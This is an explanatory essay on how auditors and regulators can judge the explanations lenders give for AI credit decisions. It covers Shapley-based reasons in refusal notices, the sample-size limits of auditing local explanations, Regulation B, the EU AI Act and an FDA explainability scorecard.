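A lender and its loan officers both want fewer bad decisions, so the lender has a reason to give its officers honest scores. But when an auditor examines the lender, the lender wants to pass. It may have chosen the model, the explanation method and the score, and it may show the auditor only some of its decisions. A score can still reveal some bad explanations, but a good score is weak evidence unless the auditor knows how the lender produced it.

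### When the audited party chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting adversarial when the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. It doesn't have to lie. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank can choose among several defensible explanations. The researchers identify four choices that give it this freedom:

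- **The method.** Four methods explained one model's prediction about the same person's income. One gave great weight to the first of 12 features, while another gave the most weight to the ninth.
- **The settings.** Even a single method can offer many answers. On German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactual explanations existed for each person.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their Shapley explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.
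- **The reference data.** Shapley methods compare a person with a reference group. In an artificial example, replacing one population group with the whole population moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

A regulator could fix the method, settings and reference data in advance, but a bank with two equally accurate models could still choose the one with the more convenient explanations.

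Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chose. This is convincing when the question is whether the model discriminates, but less so when the law requires the explanation itself to be accurate, because the examiner then also has to check what the bank told people.

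There is also some evidence that explanations can make audits more efficient. *XAudit* (2022) found that they significantly reduced the average number of queries needed to audit a model, although the number remained high in the worst cases. But the paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor has to worry about those when the bank being audited wants to pass.

### How many cases does an auditor need?

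An auditor who can't query the model might see only a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how large that sample has to be.

They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant. For example, "refused because of two missed payments" might be meant to hold for everyone with a similar income and credit history. They define two quantities:

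local error = share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree

explainability loss = share of all explanations whose local error is at or above a chosen limit γ

They count the explanations that exceed a limit because an average could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

An auditor can check a rule only against people who fall inside its region. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000 and the auditor has 5,000 other files, there is a 61% chance that none of them falls inside it. The explanation could then be made up without contradicting anything in the sample.

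Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem can't be avoided by clever statistics. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditing method, there is some model and explainer for which the auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. With fewer, the auditor's estimate of the explainability loss will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that, with high probability, produces an accurate estimate from about this many cases, ignoring constants and logarithms:

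cases needed ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the limit γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the final estimate. If λ is 1 in 10,000 and the other three values are all 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million cases. Another method might need fewer, but every method needs more cases as regions shrink.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose an explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a straight boundary within a ball. Either the explanation is wrong about at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. For 10 features, that limit is one case in 19,683. For 20, the number in the German credit data,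 it is one in 1.2 billion.

The lower bound concerns the hardest models and explainers, and real loan applications don't lie on spheres, so some explanations will be much easier to check. The researchers think that Anchors, which searches for rules that cover as many cases as possible, can produce auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their results don't cover Shapley methods, which don't give a region or a rule where an explanation applies, so an auditor can't check whether it holds there.

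An auditor who can submit invented applications is in a much better position, because they could place 100 of them inside one region. If the true local error were 10%, the estimate would usually be within 6 percentage points. The invented applications would have to resemble real ones, since the model might behave differently on unusual ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving a third-party auditor more access as the only way forward, though they leave open what kind of access would be enough. They also stress that passing their test is necessary for trusting an explainer but not sufficient, because rules that match the model can still mislead.

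### Which reasons should a credit notice name?

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons for complex models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as their main case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related fields into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as credit history.
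2. Choose an approved reference profile.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

In the loan refusal discussed earlier, delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds of default and inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization add 4, but only together, so each gets a share of 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries. Other scores can be calculated for the same notice and its rivals:

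| Reasons named | Average Shapley share (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Utilization and delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utilization and inquiries | 2.25 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Utilization and credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

Here comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the fall in log-odds, and removing a factor means changing it to its reference value. The Shapley ranking and sufficiency prefer the bank's notice, while comprehensiveness prefers utilization and delinquency. (Credit history could replace utilization in that pair with the same result.)

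The difference could matter a great deal to the applicant, whose log-odds are 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above it. If the utilization figure is an error, correcting it would bring the applicant down to 5.5 and reverse the refusal. But the notice points to delinquency and inquiries. Correcting delinquency alone would leave the applicant at 6.5, and correcting inquiries alone would leave them at 7, so the refusal would stand in either case.

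An auditor might not be able to judge a lender's notices by a faithfulness score. Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to maximizing a version of faithfulness correlation. If the lender wrote its notices this way and reported that score, they would always get the highest possible score for their length.

### What Regulation B settles

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives in a notice must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

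The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender in the example could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but a lender whose model uses dozens of factors would have to choose among them.

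The interpretation also describes two acceptable methods of choosing reasons, without requiring either. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. People who only just passed average 35 and 40, so the first method gives credit history as the main reason. All applicants average 30 and 45, so the second gives income. A lender naming one main reason could defend either credit history or income.

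Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval threshold better suits the purpose of a notice, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile on each feature. With that profile, a notice could list an applicant's three recent inquiries as a reason for refusal even if applicants who were barely approved also had three.

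Both of the CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. When two factors matter only together, the rules do not specify whether or how to divide the effect between them. Dividing it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. But one purpose of the notices is to help applicants find errors, which is a reason to give more prominence to a factor whose correction would remove all 4 points.

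Recent changes have left these duties in place. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule on Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Shanklin and colleagues note that it kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants worse because of a protected characteristic.

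The CFPB also issued a circular telling lenders that use AI not to rely on the agency's sample checklist of reasons when those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. It withdrew the circular in 2025, but the accuracy requirement does not depend on it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems. The draft that Bordt and colleagues examined required these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it did not specify what this meant technically.

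Article 86 of the Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, gives affected people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that uses the system, such as the lender, must provide the explanation.

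These provisions now apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a later chapter, so that article has applied since August 2, 2026. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender might dispute whether an applicant can invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

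Neither Regulation B nor these articles of the AI Act sets a numerical threshold for the quality of an explanation, so a lender does not comply merely by having a faithfulness score of 0.9, or break the rules merely by having no score. A score can be evidence about a legal question, such as whether the lender named a factor that its model really used, but someone still has to explain how the score bears on that question.

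Technical standards might eventually make this connection, but the EU gave delays in preparing them as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Existing research toolkits each leave gaps, so an auditor's choice of toolkit affects what goes unmeasured. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the M4 benchmark measures faithfulness but not robustness, OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and Quantus's results are hard to match to human judgment.

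### Four separate results for medical devices

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed a scorecard that reports several results side by side. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four criteria: consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness (the effect on the user's performance).

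The scorecard also has a descriptive part that covers the explanation method and software, the intended audience and task, the known limitations and failures, and how the researchers validated the method. The proposal is meant to start a discussion and does not bind device makers.

Lago and colleagues tried it on a model that looks for lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half with one lesion, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained the model on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 mm, so that it would sometimes fail. They produced heat maps with Eigen CAM, which summarizes the main patterns in the network's activity, and Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model and records the effect.

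To test consistency, the researchers varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heat maps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known the explanations were unreliable. On plausibility, Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM at highlighting the lesion.

Separate results help a regulator find out what went wrong. If a heat map misses the lesion but has high fidelity, the model itself may be relying on the wrong part of the image. If it misses the lesion and has low fidelity, the explanation method is more likely to be at fault. A regulator could not tell from an average of the two scores whether to ask for a new model or a new heat map. The case study covered only the first three criteria, so it doesn't show whether either kind of map helps radiologists.

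### What scores can do in an audit

A score has the advantage of being repeatable. Auditors who run the same code on the same model and files should get the same number, apart from any random sampling, whereas experts who read the same refusal letters may disagree about them. If an auditor's number differs from the one the lender reported, the auditor can ask about that specific discrepancy.

The same property makes scores good at detecting change. Suppose an auditor scores the explanations for 400 fixed applications before and after a software update. If the change per application has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change has a standard error of 0.01, so a fall of 0.05 in the average is very unlikely to be noise. The fall could come from the model or from the explanation method, but either way the auditor has a reason to investigate the update, even if the lender described it as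 minor. The auditor should keep some of the applications secret so that the lender can't tune its system to them.

A minimum standard can also rule out the worst explanations. Though skeptical, Bordt and colleagues accept that sanity checks can exclude unreasonable methods, such as those that don't respond to changes in the model. But they deny that such checks can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

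For credit notices, one such check follows almost directly from Regulation B, which allows a notice to name only factors that the model scored. An auditor with query access can vary a named factor across many applications and see whether the output ever changes. If it never does, the model probably ignores that factor, which would make the notice wrong. The applications need to differ from one another, because a factor may have no effect on one application if another bad entry already triggers the full penalty.

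Even a check this clear can miss false notices when the auditor applies it only to a sample. If 300 randomly chosen notices all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all notices would fail. For a lender that sends a million notices a year, that still allows about 10,000 false ones. If they all went to one small group of applicants, a random sample could easily miss them, so the auditor should also sample the groups most at risk. If the lender chose the 300 notices, the auditor can infer very little about the others.

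Minimum standards work better against carelessness than against deceit. A lender that forgot to update its explanations after replacing its model would probably fail to meet them, but one trying to cheat could use the same tricks that raise comprehensiveness scores for randomly highlighted words.

### What should a lender disclose with a score?

Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting exactly what a score tests, together with the reasons for testing that. An auditor needs more than this when the lender has an interest in the result:

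- **The claim.** The lender should say what its explanations assert, for example that correcting the named factors would lower the risk score, and which applicants the claim covers. Without this, nobody can tell whether the score tests the right thing.
- **The system.** This includes the versions of the model and the explanation method, all settings, and the reference profile. The auditor must also be able to confirm that the model under test is the one that decides real applications.
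- **The calculation.** The lender should state which inputs it changed, what replaced the original values, which responses counted as a success and how it combined them.
- **The cases.** The auditor needs to know who selected them and how, how many there were, and how the scores varied. Results for the worst cases and for separate groups matter because an average can hide them.
- **The comparisons.** A score of 0.6 means little until the auditor knows what random explanations, or explanations taken from other applicants, would get.
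- **The other results.** The lender should report every score and setting it tried, including the unfavorable ones.

Someone other than the lender must also be able to repeat the calculation. Lenders may object that this would expose trade secrets, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect strong resistance to any rule that makes companies publish their models. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would meet much of that objection. The public would then have to trust the auditor, rather than the lender, about the score.

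The lender could disclose that its notice to the refused applicant named the two factors with the largest Shapley shares. The lender could also disclose that correcting both would lower the log-odds by 5.5, and that correcting utilization alone, which the notice omits, would lower them by 4. An auditor could verify each statement with a few queries, and a regulator could then decide whether leaving out utilization was acceptable.
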